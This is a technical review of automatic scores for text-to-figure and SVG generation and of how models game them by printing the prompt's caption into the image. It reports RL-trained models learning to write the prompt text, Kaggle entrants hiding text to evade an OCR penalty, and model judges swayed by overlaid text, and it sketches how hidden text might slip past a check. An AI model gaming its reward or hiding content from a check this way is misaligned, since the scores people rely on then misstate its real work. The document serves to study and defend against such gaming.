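CLIPScore does not always do worse than a reference-image score. Zini and colleagues asked 40 people to rate how well generated SVG images matched their prompts. On 461 test images, the correlation with these ratings was 0.38 for CLIPScore and 0.35 for DINO similarity. These people judged the match with the prompt, whereas the DeTikZify experts judged resemblance to an original, so the question that researchers put to people affects which score looks better. (The study also gives CLIPScore a correlation of 0.81 across eight whole models, but its own table of averages yields only about 0.2.)

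SVGauge combines two comparisons. It gives a weight of 0.6 to the similarity between the generated image and the reference. For the other 0.4, a captioning model describes the generated image, and a text encoder compares the description with the prompt. The combination reached a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the image part alone and 0.37 for the text part alone. However, the text part gives copied captions another way to raise the score. If the captioning model repeats a prompt printed in the image, its description will match the prompt even if the image contains no drawing.

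### Matching patches with an encoder trained on figures

DreamSim and CLIP learned mostly from photographs and other web images. For TikZilla, Greisinger and Eger trained a newer version of DeTikZify further on their larger TikZ dataset and used its encoder. DeTikZify has to write code that redraws the figure it receives, so its encoder learns to keep details such as shapes, connections and labels.

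This encoder produces an embedding for each patch of the image instead of a single one for the whole. To compare two images, the TikZilla measure uses Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Here each image is a distribution of patches, and the distance between two patches is one minus their cosine similarity.

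For a reference image with patch embeddings **x**₁ to **x**ₘ and a generated image with patch embeddings **y**₁ to **y**ₙ, the score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} F_{ij}D_{ij}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} F_{ij}}, \qquad D_{ij} = 1-\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j)$$

The flow *F*ᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from reference patch *i* to generated patch *j*. Each reference patch sends 1/*m* and each generated patch receives 1/*n*, so the flows add up to 1. The measure uses the set of flows that meets these conditions at the lowest total cost.

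Suppose the reference has two patches, a circle and a label. One generated image contains the same two things in the opposite order, and another contains only copied text. The distances below are invented.

| Reference patch | Drawing: label | Drawing: circle | Copy: first text patch | Copy: second text patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Label | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

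Each patch has a weight of one half. For the drawing, the plan with the least mismatch pairs circle with circle and label with label. Its mismatch is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, so the score is 0.85. For the copy, every plan has a mismatch of (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, so the score is 0.55. Both text patches resemble the label, but the label has only enough weight for one of them. The rest of the text has to be paired with the circle, which it resembles much less.

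This limits the gain from copying text, because copied text can match only the share of the reference that is text. If three of four reference patches were labels, a page of copied text would score 1 − (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 ≈ 0.73. Real patches are also less separate than in this example, since a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image into each patch's embedding.

The encoder responds to words. DeTikZify has to read a figure's labels to write them into the code, and Belouadi and colleagues chose SigLIP as the starting point partly because it handled text-heavy images well. Any resistance to copying therefore comes from comparing the image with a reference, not from ignoring text.

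### Why a correlation of 0.71 is not proof of resistance

Greisinger and Eger compared the measure with ratings from nine experts, who each judged 30 items with figures from four or five models. The scale ran from 1, for code that didn't compile, to 5, for a figure ready to publish.

| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.260 |
| Similarity of the code | 0.307 |
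| DreamSim | 0.586 |
| TikZilla measure, encoder trained on the older dataset | 0.698 |
| TikZilla measure, encoder trained on the new dataset | 0.714 |

Switching from general encoders to a figure encoder made a much larger difference than the extra training data did. But some of the rated figures came from models the team had trained to raise this same score, so the test isn't fully independent.

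A score can also correlate well with human ratings and still fail completely on copied captions. Suppose people rate 1,000 figures and put the 50 copied captions at the bottom. An automatic score ranks the other 950 exactly as people do but puts all 50 copies at the top. The rank correlation is still 0.715, about the same as for the TikZilla measure. This example isn't evidence that the TikZilla measure has the flaw, but someone has to test for it separately, for example by adding the caption to figures that people have already rated and recomputing the score.

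Belouadi and colleagues had used a similar measure in their 2025 work on TikZero, with an encoder trained on less data. Its correlation with the 2024 expert judgments was 0.456 for single figures, compared with 0.436 for SelfSim. For whole systems the correlation rose from 0.642 to 0.911, but with only four systems that difference means little. The measure differs from SelfSim in both its encoder and how it compares patches, so the result doesn't show how much Earth Mover's Distance contributed.

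The correlations of 0.46 and 0.71 are compatible because large differences in quality are easier to rank than small ones. The 2024 experts compared four attempts at the same figure, while the 2026 ratings covered everything from failed code to nearly finished figures.

### Questions about the image

If no human-made figure exists, an evaluator can have a model look at the image and answer questions. *TIFA* (2023) is an early score of this kind. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, and another model answers them from the image. The score is

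$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

The TIFA benchmark contains 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. For the prompt "parent pointing at child", the questions might be who is pointing at the child and who the parent is pointing at. A model that can read text could answer both from a blank page with only those four words on it. It could also answer "How many states are there?" from a copied caption about three states.

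VQAScore needs only one question. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the whole prompt into the template "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image, question})$$

VQAScore can take account of word order, whereas CLIP tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". On Winoground, a test with pairs of similar captions and images, CLIPScore matched everything correctly in 7.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. VQAScore did two to five times as well as methods like CLIPScore, and Lin and colleagues also found that it agreed better with human ratings of generated images.

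But a model that is better at processing language can also extract more from a copied caption. CLIP may pick up a few distinctive words, while a question-answering model can use the whole sentence, including who does what to whom. The question quotes the caption, so the same string appears in both the question and the picture. The word "show" can also be read literally, so that a picture of the sentence counts as showing it. VQAScore's own model also uses CLIP's image encoder, which responds strongly to text.

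*DEPICT* (October 2026) combines both approaches. A model answers each question once from the image and once from the prompt, and the score depends on how well the answers agree. The score also includes the original VQAScore question. When answering from the image, the model is instructed to "use only the visual evidence in the image". This may discourage guessing from general knowledge, but a caption printed in the image is also visual evidence.

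### Model judges and images with words on them

A model judge grades an image against its prompt, often with a list of criteria. Judges can do better than CLIPScore on images that consist mainly of words. *Type-R* (2024) compared its tool for correcting spelling in generated images with two TextDiffuser models that often produced words without a meaningful background. The TextDiffuser models had higher CLIP scores, but a GPT judge rated the tool's images as better matches for their prompts. The tool is meant for images that should contain text, so this isn't a clean test of caption copying.

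Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested copying more directly. They had DALL-E 3 generate 500 images of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. They altered many of the prompts, so the images matched the original prompts to different degrees. They then wrote the full original prompt on each image and asked the judges to grade it again. In another version, they wrote only "Reference Image", which controls for the presence of text.

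The table averages the published scores over the five types of image.

| Judge | Original | "Reference Image" added | Full prompt added | Rise with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.71 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.76 | 8% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 1.34 | 1.61 | 2.16 | 62% |

For four of the five judges, the control text made little difference, so the rise came mainly from the prompt's own words. A single keyword from the prompt usually had a smaller effect than the full prompt. On the four types of image where the team tried both, the keyword raised GPT-4o's average by about 5%, compared with 22% for the full prompt.

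Some changes that added no words also raised the scores. Black borders raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by about 10% on the same four types, more than the full prompt did. These judges were therefore unstable in general, and copied text was one of several things that could change their scores. All the images still contained a drawing, so the results don't show what score a page with only the caption would get.

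### Tests of newer judges

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models on a different task, grading written answers to questions about an image. They wrote the question or some of its keywords on the image and measured how much the grade changed. If *y* is the original grade from 1 to 10 and *y′* the new one, the stability for one item is

$$1 - \frac{|y-y'|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}$$

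The formula treats increases and decreases alike, so a change from 8 to 9 or from 8 to 7 gives 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. The average stability was 0.874, with 0.933 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.908 for GPT-5.1 and 0.767 for the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These values don't show whether the words raised or lowered the grades.

A more basic problem in the same study is that some judges evidently rely heavily on the text they receive, even when the task depends on the picture. When the study replaced the image with a black rectangle, grades should have fallen sharply because the judge could no longer check the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's grades fell by 91% of the possible amount on average, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 19%.

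*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested more recent models in October. The models graded edited photographs from 1 to 10, with and without a text overlay. The paper also measured how much the grades varied when nothing relevant had changed, by resubmitting the same image and by submitting a version with no real alteration. The table uses the larger of these two noise levels.

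| Judge | Average change with text overlay | Noise level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o with a rubric for image editing | 0.89 | 0.44 |

These are changes, up or down, in the grade for following the instruction. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they are hard to distinguish from noise. The other three judges clearly responded to the text. When the judges compared two edits, however, putting the overlay on one tended to make them prefer the other.

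The tasks differ, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the 2025 results. An image editor should change only what was requested, so a judge has a good reason to penalise unrequested text. A generator has no original image to preserve, and its judge may treat the same text as part of the answer. Huang and colleagues also point out that the 2025 study didn't verify that its changes preserved image quality. That matters less for this comparison, because damage to an image should lower its grade, and the grades rose.

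When a model compares two images, their order is another source of error. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5 Plus's decisions, while repeating the same question reversed 10.5%. An evaluator should therefore run every comparison in both orders before attributing a preference to copied text.

### Instructions, layout questions and masking

The easiest defence is to tell the judge to ignore the text. Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini to disregard "superficial or stylistic perturbations" that didn't affect how well the image matched the prompt. The full prompt still raised its scores by 5.3%, compared with 5.8% under the standard instruction and 6.0% when the model was asked to reason step by step. The instruction didn't mention written words, and this judge was among the least sensitive to them. A more specific instruction might work better with another model, but there is little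 reason to rely on one without testing it.

Telling a judge to check each input separately has helped somewhat. Lee and colleagues had three judges break the task into criteria and inspect the question, the image and the answer in turn. Average reliability over their nine tests rose from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B. Only one of the tests involved writing on the image.

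Questions about layout are harder to answer from a caption. For the cycle of three states, a judge can answer "Does the figure show three states?" by reading the caption. "How many closed shapes have an arrow leaving them?" is a better question because it is about the drawing, though a model could still work out the answer "three" from a printed caption. Some questions should have "no" as the right answer, such as whether any arrow returns to the shape it started from, so that a model can't score well by always agreeing. None of the judge studies above tested such questions as a defence.

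An evaluator can mask the text in a figure and ask about the shapes and arrows, then show the original image and ask whether the labels are correct. A page of copied text would fail the first part even if it did well on the second. Reporting the two results separately also avoids penalising a figure for labels it needs.

Another option is to check separately for unwanted text. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a check of this kind, added to training because some reward models encouraged unrequested, garbled text. An evaluator can ask a judge whether the image contains words that the prompt didn't call for, and report the answer alongside the main score.

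Before choosing one of these scores, an evaluator can try it on a few dozen captions, each with three images: the human-made figure, the same figure with the caption added, and the caption alone on a white page. Adding the caption should not raise the score, and the caption alone should score far below the figure. This test takes little work and, unlike a correlation with human ratings, directly checks whether the score rewards copying.

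The correlations in the table are for single images and come from different studies, so they are only a rough guide to how the families compare.

| Family | What it needs | How copying can still raise it | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-image scores | A human-made image for each caption | The reference contains many of the same words | DreamSim: 0.42 in DeTikZify and 0.59 in TikZilla; DINO similarity: 0.35 for SVG images |
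| Encoder trained on figures, with patch matching | A human-made figure and an encoder trained on similar figures | Copied text matches the text patches of the reference | 0.71 in TikZilla; 0.46 for the earlier version on the DeTikZify judgments |
| Question-based scores and model judges | A capable vision-language model, but no reference | The model answers from the printed caption or gives credit for it | VQAScore agrees better than CLIPScore on general images; judges vary by model and task |

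## Writing prompts and rules for a fair test

A test can encourage copying no matter which score the evaluator uses. Many tests of figure generation use captions from research papers, and authors write those captions for readers who can see the figure. A model that receives only the caption has to invent whatever is missing, and the easiest material to use is the caption's own words.

### What captions leave out

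The caption study by Greisinger and Eger shows how common this problem is. Of the 200 captions, 74% came from papers and the rest from a question-and-answer site for LaTeX users. The annotators checked whether each caption named the type of figure, mentioned visual details such as colours and layout, included words that appear in the figure, or gave numbers and formulas. They also noted references to something outside the figure, such as "see Sec. 3". (Such a phrase is a handy sign of copying, because hardly any figure needs it.)

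Most captions scored 1 or 2 on the five-point scale for usefulness. A 1 meant that the caption was just a label or irrelevant text, and a 2 meant that it was relevant but vague or incomplete. A 5 meant that the caption was so complete that the figure was almost unnecessary. One annotator rated all 200, and two others rated 30 figures each as a check. Their agreement was 0.35 for exact ratings and 0.63 with partial credit for near misses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The individual ratings are therefore rough, but confusing a 1 with a 2 wouldn't change the overall finding.

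The main annotator also wrote a full description of each figure. Greisinger and Eger compared these descriptions with the captions and with descriptions that vision-language models generated from the figures. BLEU-4 measures overlap in runs of up to four words, and the similarity column shows how close the sentence embeddings are.

| Text compared with the human description | BLEU-4 | Similarity of meaning | Length relative to captions |
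|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 0.003 | 0.355 | 1.0 |
| Description by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.068 | 0.744 | 3.7 |
| Description by GPT-4o | 0.089 | 0.777 | 3.6 |
| Description by another person | 0.094 | 0.815 | 3.1 |

Two people describing the same figure choose different words, so even the human BLEU-4 score is low. GPT-4o's descriptions scored close to the human level on both measures, while the captions scored far below it.

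Fuller prompts also led to better figures. When GPT-4o received descriptions instead of captions, the DreamSim similarity of its figures to the human-made ones rose from 0.469 to 0.568, though slightly fewer of its programs compiled (76% compared with 80%). A model with more to draw seems likely to copy less, but Greisinger and Eger did not count copied words under either kind of prompt.

Using descriptions instead of captions also changes the test from designing a suitable figure to mostly following instructions. The model that writes the descriptions can leave out details or make them up. In TikZilla's main test, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and was also one of the systems tested. Evaluators who keep using captions could have people rate them first and report the results for vague captions separately.

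### When the prompt contains the labels

A good description usually quotes the figure's labels, so more of the prompt's words belong in the picture. For example, the invented prompt "Three circles in a ring, labelled Idle, Running and Stopped, with an arrow from each to the next" has 18 words, and a correct drawing has to show three of them, or 17%. If a prompt asked for no labels and the drawing still showed 17% of its words, all of that text would be unrequested.

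A figure can also legitimately repeat a long run of words from its prompt. If the prompt asks for an axis titled "Mean validation loss over five random seeds", a correct plot contains seven consecutive words from the prompt. A rule that flags runs of six or more words would count that plot as a copy. Before generating any images, the evaluator therefore needs to decide which words each figure may contain.

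| Kind of prompt | Invented example | Text that belongs in the image | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words needed | A red circle to the left of a blue square | None | Any visible word |
| Labels given | Three circles labelled Idle, Running and Stopped | The three labels | Other words, and missing labels |
| Labels left open | Training loss for two optimisers | Axis titles, numbers and a legend | Long runs from the caption |
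| Exact wording requested | A poster that reads "Mind the step" | The requested words | Spelling and completeness |

When a prompt gives the labels, the evaluator can list the allowed strings. The list should contain whole labels, because a model could build a sentence from individually allowed words. It should also set how often each label may appear and allow harmless variants, such as different capitalization. Axis numbers are easier to allow as a group than to list.

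A fixed list of labels works badly when the prompt leaves the wording open, because a good figure may say "Step 1" where the human author wrote "Stage 1". In such cases, it is safer to use the list from the human-made figure only as a guide and to flag long runs of copied text.

The prompt should state the rule about text in the same words for every model. Otherwise the test may penalise a model for including a title that the prompt didn't forbid. The 2023 TikZ study told models not to include the caption and the 2025 study did not, so the two studies' copying rates are hard to compare.

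Prompts that request exact wording belong in a separate test. Wizwand's *SOTA Visual Text Rendering benchmarks and papers with code* lists several benchmarks for rendering text, including LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K, and gives OCR accuracy as the metric for some entries. An image that contains every requested word succeeds in such a test, but the same overlap in a drawing test could mean that the model drew nothing. If the two scores were averaged, good lettering could make up for poor drawings.

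### Prompts with content that people can check

Zhang, Eger and colleagues (2025) built the prompts in *ScImage* from templates instead of captions. They wrote 101 templates with gaps for objects, colours, positions and numbers, and filled each in four ways to get 404 prompts. Each prompt tests numeric, spatial or attribute content, or a combination. The prompt for a transparent box with 3 red balls and 5 black balls, for example, tests both numbers and colours.

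An image that only printed that prompt would show no balls in a box, so a person checking it would mark it wrong. Eleven scientists graded the images for correctness, relevance and scientific style. Seven models produced 2,828 images from the English prompts, including 308 that failed to compile and scored zero. The correlation between the scientists' ratings ranged from 0.62 to 0.73, depending on the criterion. Zhang and colleagues valued the annotation at about $3,000 for roughly 3,000 images, so human grading need not be very expensive.

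Standard automatic metrics also correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A vision-language model could do the counting instead, with the text masked so that the model can't read "3 red balls" from a printed prompt.

Templates make it easy to sort prompts by the text the image needs. ScImage's design accounts for required labels and legends and includes a category for additional annotations, so an evaluator could report those prompts separately. But the prompts are simpler than real requests. Zhang and colleagues left out rare technical terms to avoid bias and simplified complex objects such as circuits. A model could do well on these prompts and still copy a difficult caption from a paper into the image.

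### Kaggle's penalty for text

In 2025, the machine-learning contest site Kaggle ran "Drawing with LLMs", in which entrants built systems that turned a description into an SVG drawing. According to Ansah's *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*, each file could be at most 10,000 bytes, could use only approved SVG elements and attributes, and could not contain pixel images or external data. One of Ansah's sample prompts is "Purple pyramids spiraling around a bronze cone", which can be drawn without any text.

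A copy of the scoring code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, shows how the scoring worked:

1. The program renders the drawing at 384 by 384 pixels, crops it slightly and blurs it with several filters.
2. PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model from Google, answers multiple-choice questions about the blurred image. The question score *q* is the average probability it gives to the right answers.
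3. A small network uses the blurred image's CLIP embedding to predict how attractive people would find it. This is the aesthetic score *a*.
4. PaliGemma 2 transcribes any text in a sharper version of the image, and the program counts the characters, *n*.

The score for the drawing is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{0.8/q + 0.2/a} \times \min\left(1,\; e^{\,4-n}\right)$$

The first part is a weighted harmonic mean in which the question score counts four times as much as the aesthetic score. The second part is the penalty, which leaves the score unchanged for up to four characters but reduces it to 37% of its value for five, 14% for six and 0.25% for ten.

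The penalty applies to all text, whether or not it comes from the prompt. This suits drawings that need no words, but a flow chart with a single box labelled "Input layer" would lose more than 99.9% of its score. OCR errors also lower the score. If the model misread a row of tick marks as five ones, a good drawing would lose 63% of its score.

The code doesn't include a reason for the penalty or for the four free characters. One plausible reason for the penalty is that PaliGemma 2 could read an answer printed in the drawing. Four characters are still enough to print a short answer such as "red" or "cone".

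The penalty didn't keep text out of the winning entries. clarkkev, who placed fourth, wrote in *SVG Diffusion* that the top two "figured out how to hide text in their SVGs", while the third and fifth found ways to optimise the aesthetic score directly. By this account, clarkkev was the only one of the top five who did not attack the metrics. The account is brief and comes from a competitor, and it doesn't explain how the top two hid the text or what the text was.

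Under this formula, hiding text from the check could raise a drawing's score. Suppose a drawing has a question score of 0.8 and an aesthetic score of 0.5, for a total of 0.71. If text in the image raised the question score to 1, the total would rise to 0.83 as long as the check found no more than four characters, however many the image contained. If the check found five, the total would fall to 0.31.

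The code may also have left a gap, because the questions and the text check used different versions of the image. Fine marks might break up letters in the sharper version and then disappear in the blurring, so that PaliGemma 2 could read the words while answering the questions. clarkkev's account doesn't show whether anyone did this. An evaluator can close the gap by running the text check on both the original image and the exact image that the scoring model receives.

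For scientific figures, reporting unlisted words (those not on the allowed list) next to the score is probably better than multiplying the score by a penalty. Readers can then see how much unwanted text there was, and an OCR error doesn't wipe out a good result. If a contest needs a single number, the organisers could count only unlisted words and decide how many to allow without penalty by running the same check on human-made figures.

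### Two control images

Before testing any models, the evaluator should score two control images for each prompt whose image needs no words: the caption alone on a white page, and a correct drawing without words. If the caption pages score higher on average than the drawings, the similarity metric is unfit for the test.

The evaluator should report how often the caption scores higher than the drawing, as well as the two averages. If the drawings score higher on average but the caption scores higher on 30 prompts out of 100, a model can still gain by copying the caption on those 30.

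A plain caption is too easy a test for a score that includes a text penalty. Under Kaggle's formula it would score close to zero as long as the OCR worked, but hidden text could still avoid the penalty. The controls should therefore include correct drawings with the caption added in pale grey, in very small type or with thin lines across the letters. None of these additions should raise the score.

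When a prompt requires labels, a drawing without words would be incomplete, so the evaluator can instead compare the caption page with a correct, fully labelled figure.

### A sample report

All the numbers below are invented. They describe a test with 150 prompts that need no words and 150 that give the labels. CLIPScore is the cosine multiplied by 100, and the redacted score is calculated after replacing all text with blank space of the same size. "Extra words" is the average number of visible words per image that are not on the allowed list. People rated each original image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt.

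| Prompts | Image | CLIPScore | After redaction | Extra words | Missing labels | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No words needed | Correct drawing without words | 27.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 | – | 4.6 |
| No words needed | Caption only | 33.5 | 4.0 | 13.8 | – | 1.0 |
| No words needed | Model A | 31.0 | 21.5 | 9.4 | – | 2.6 |
| No words needed | Model B | 26.0 | 25.8 | 0.2 | – | 3.9 |
| Labels given | Human-made figure | 30.0 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 0% | 4.7 |
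| Labels given | Model A | 32.0 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 8% | 3.0 |
| Labels given | Model B | 29.0 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 11% | 3.8 |

The caption page scores 6.5 points higher than the correct drawing, so the original CLIPScore is unfit for ranking these models. After redaction, the page is blank and scores only 4.0.

On prompts that need no words, Model A leads Model B by 5.0 points before redaction but trails by 4.3 after it, and people also prefer Model B's drawings. A single average over all 300 prompts would still put Model A ahead, with 31.5 points to Model B's 27.5.

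When prompts give labels, redaction lowers Model B's score by 9.5 points, close to the 10.0 points for human-made figures, so its text contributes about as much to the score as good labels should. Model A loses 14.5 points and adds about six unlisted words per figure. But it leaves out slightly fewer of the required labels than Model B, which matters when choosing a model for labelled diagrams.

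## When the similarity score is used to train the model

When a developer trains a model with CLIPScore or a similar score as the reward, caption copying can grow from 1% of outputs to most of them.

### From a score to a change in the model

Models that write graphics code usually start by learning to reproduce human-written programs one token at a time. This teaches them the language, but gives them no feedback on the picture. Reinforcement learning adds that feedback. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats five steps:

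1. The model writes several programs for the same caption.
2. A renderer turns each program into an image.
3. The score gives each image a reward.
4. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the output's advantage.
5. An update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For output *i* in a group of *G*, with reward *R*ᵢ, the advantage is

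$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose the caption asks for a cycle of three states, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings. The rewards below are invented.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three circles joined by three arrows | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| The same with one arrow missing | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Three circles without arrows | 0.20 | −0.07 |
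| The caption in a box | 0.38 | +0.11 |

The copy has the only positive advantage, which is also the largest in magnitude. It raises the group's average above the correct drawing's score, so the update makes the correct drawing less likely. Without the copy, the correct drawing would have had an advantage of about +0.03.

Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, a study of SVG drawing. If three of four outputs tie and the fourth scores higher, the fourth gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, however small its lead. A copy that barely outscores the drawings can therefore cause as large an update as one that outscores them easily. Greisinger and Eger left this division out when they trained TikZilla, though they did so to avoid favouring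 prompts of a particular difficulty.

Training can only reinforce what the model produces. If it copies the caption in 1% of its outputs, a group of 8 outputs, the size used for TikZilla, contains a copy about 8% of the time. A group of 64, which Rodriguez and colleagues used when training models to redraw images as SVG, would contain one about 47% of the time. They found that larger groups and, up to a point, more random sampling improved the results, but the added variety also gives a model more chances to find a shortcut.

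GRPO also limits the size of each update. In Rodriguez and colleagues' version, raising an output's probability by more than 40% in one round brings no further gain. This slows the spread of copying but doesn't prevent it. Twelve increases of 40% would take copying from 1% of outputs to 57%.

### Two models that learned to write the answer

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports an early case. The researchers trained a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, by rewarding it for drawing a given number of animals. The model instead learned to write text resembling the number. This was a typographic attack on the vision-language model that assessed the images, and it arose from training alone. It was not quite caption copying, since the model needed to convey only the number from the prompt.

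Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model that cannot process images, to generate SVGs from about 16,000 captions of photographs and icons. It received no example drawings, only rewards for its own, and it learned to print its exact prompt. In their appendix, they call the copying "common" and explain that the model used SVG's `text` element. This raised similarity scores, especially those based on CLIP.

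The appendix doesn't say how often the model copied captions, when it began or how much reward it gained by doing so. It is also unclear which reward was in use at the time. One passage describes a mixture of rewards that included a 72-billion-parameter judge, while another says the reward came solely from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The copying may have appeared in an earlier run that relied on CLIP. The case shows that training can produce caption copying, but not how fast or how far the behaviour spreads.

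One line of SVG can print a whole caption, so a model that knows SVG may do this by chance early in training. A diffusion model has to form each letter from pixels, which may be why the one in the 2023 study produced only an approximation of the right word.

### Removing or banning text

Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting text elements from the SVG before rendering it for the score. Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule, giving a reward of zero to any drawing that contained one of SVG's three text tags. For other valid drawings, their basic reward was

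$$r = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v})+1}{2}$$

where **c** and **v** are the SigLIP embeddings of the caption and the image. In the table below, both rules are applied to the four invented outputs from before, assuming that the empty box has a cosine of 0.10 once its text is gone.

| Output | Advantage with text scored | With text deleted | With text banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three circles joined by three arrows | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
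| The same with one arrow missing | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| Three circles without arrows | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| The caption in a box | +0.11 | −0.10 | −0.46 |

Both rules make the copy less likely. Under the ban, however, the three drawings get almost the same credit, because their scores are much closer to each other than to the copy's. The model therefore learns little from groups with a copy except to avoid text. Once the copies disappear, drawings are again compared only with other drawings.

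Deleting text before computing the reward doesn't discourage the model from adding captions, because a good drawing earns the same reward with or without a caption printed across it. The finished model may still add captions, and an evaluator who scores the complete image would then give credit for them.

Chen and colleagues also filtered their training data. They combined 47,513 captioned photographs with the same number of SVG illustrations, after removing illustrations of letters, Chinese characters and other text. For their own test set of single objects, they dropped every drawing with a text tag and every prompt containing any of 25 words such as "label", "logo" and "sign". This filtering removes prompts that a model could not fulfil without text. But a model can print "A red car and a blue bicycle" as easily as a prompt about a logo, so the ban has to remove the incentive to copy.

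A ban on tags would still miss letters drawn as curves or built from lines. Chen and colleagues' element counts suggest that such letters were uncommon. Their model used an average of 8.1 rectangles and 5.6 circles per drawing but only 0.5 paths, the element best suited to drawing letters. Running OCR on the rendered images would check this more directly.

Neither study trained a second model without its safeguard, so the size of the effect is unknown. The final results of Rodriguez and colleagues only hint at it. After training on photograph captions, their model's CLIPScore rose from 22.5 to 24.4 on similar captions, but by 0.1 points or less on two sets of icons and illustrations. A model that still printed its prompts would probably have gained more.

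Like the Kaggle penalty, both rules suit pictures that need no words. A model trained this way for scientific figures would get no reward for correct labels, and under a ban it would learn to leave them out. Deleting only long runs of caption words before scoring would suit figures better, though none of these studies tried it.

### Adding another reward

Rodriguez and colleagues also added a model judge to the reward. Whether this helps depends on how strongly the judge prefers a drawing to a copy, and on how much weight it has. If *w* is the judge's weight, the correct drawing earns more than the copy when

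$$w \times (\text{judge's grade for drawing} - \text{judge's grade for copy}) > \text{copy's lead in similarity}$$

In the example, the copy's similarity score is 0.12 higher than the drawing's. If the judge scores the drawing 0.9 and the copy 0.3, the judge's score needs a weight above 0.2 for the drawing to earn the higher total reward. If the judge gives credit for the printed caption and scores the copy 0.8, the weight has to exceed 1.2. A judge that relies on text in the image is therefore a weak safeguard, even if it usually grades drawings well.

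The judges in this study answered yes-or-no questions. The easier one was whether the drawing resembled the description, and the harder one was whether it matched the description clearly, accurately and attractively. Neither question mentioned written words. Asking whether the drawing contained unrequested text would target caption copying more directly.

Chen and colleagues also tested adding a reward for DINO similarity to a reference image where one was available. Depending on the size of the DINO network, accuracy on questions about the images ranged from 0.594 to 0.597, compared with 0.596 without the extra reward. Predicted human preference rose slightly in most cases, but the drawings became less varied. Since the text ban applied throughout, these results don't show whether the extra reward alone would reduce copying.

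### Rewarding similarity to a human-made figure

In TikZilla, Greisinger and Eger rewarded each generated figure for its similarity to the human-made original, not to the prompt. They used the patch-matching measure described earlier, which should score a page of copied text low. For scientific figures, this is more promising than banning text, because correct labels can still raise the reward.

Greisinger and Eger also froze the image encoder that calculated the reward, to reduce reward hacking. If training could change the encoder too, the encoder might learn to give all images similar embeddings, which would raise the reward without improving the figures. Freezing prevents this but leaves any existing weakness in place, such as a tendency to respond to printed captions. They didn't compare frozen and unfrozen encoders, so their results don't show how much freezing helped.

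The study compared four rewards, starting each time from the same 3-billion-parameter model. To avoid judging a model by its own reward, it used DINO similarity, LPIPS (an older measure of visual similarity) and code similarity. Higher scores are better on all three here, so the study presumably reversed LPIPS, which is normally a distance.

| Reward used in training | DINO similarity | LPIPS | Code similarity | Programs that compiled |
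|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore between images | 0.751 | 0.418 | 0.221 | 97% |
| DreamSim | 0.759 | 0.439 | 0.223 | 99% |
| Patch matching, encoder trained on older dataset | 0.789 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 97% |
| Patch matching, encoder trained on new dataset | 0.809 | 0.451 | 0.234 | 98% |

The patch-matching reward with the newer encoder came first on all three similarity measures. The differences were small in LPIPS and code similarity and larger in DINO similarity. These results support the choice of encoder. But all four rewards compared images with images, and the study didn't count copied words, so it doesn't show which reward best prevents copying.

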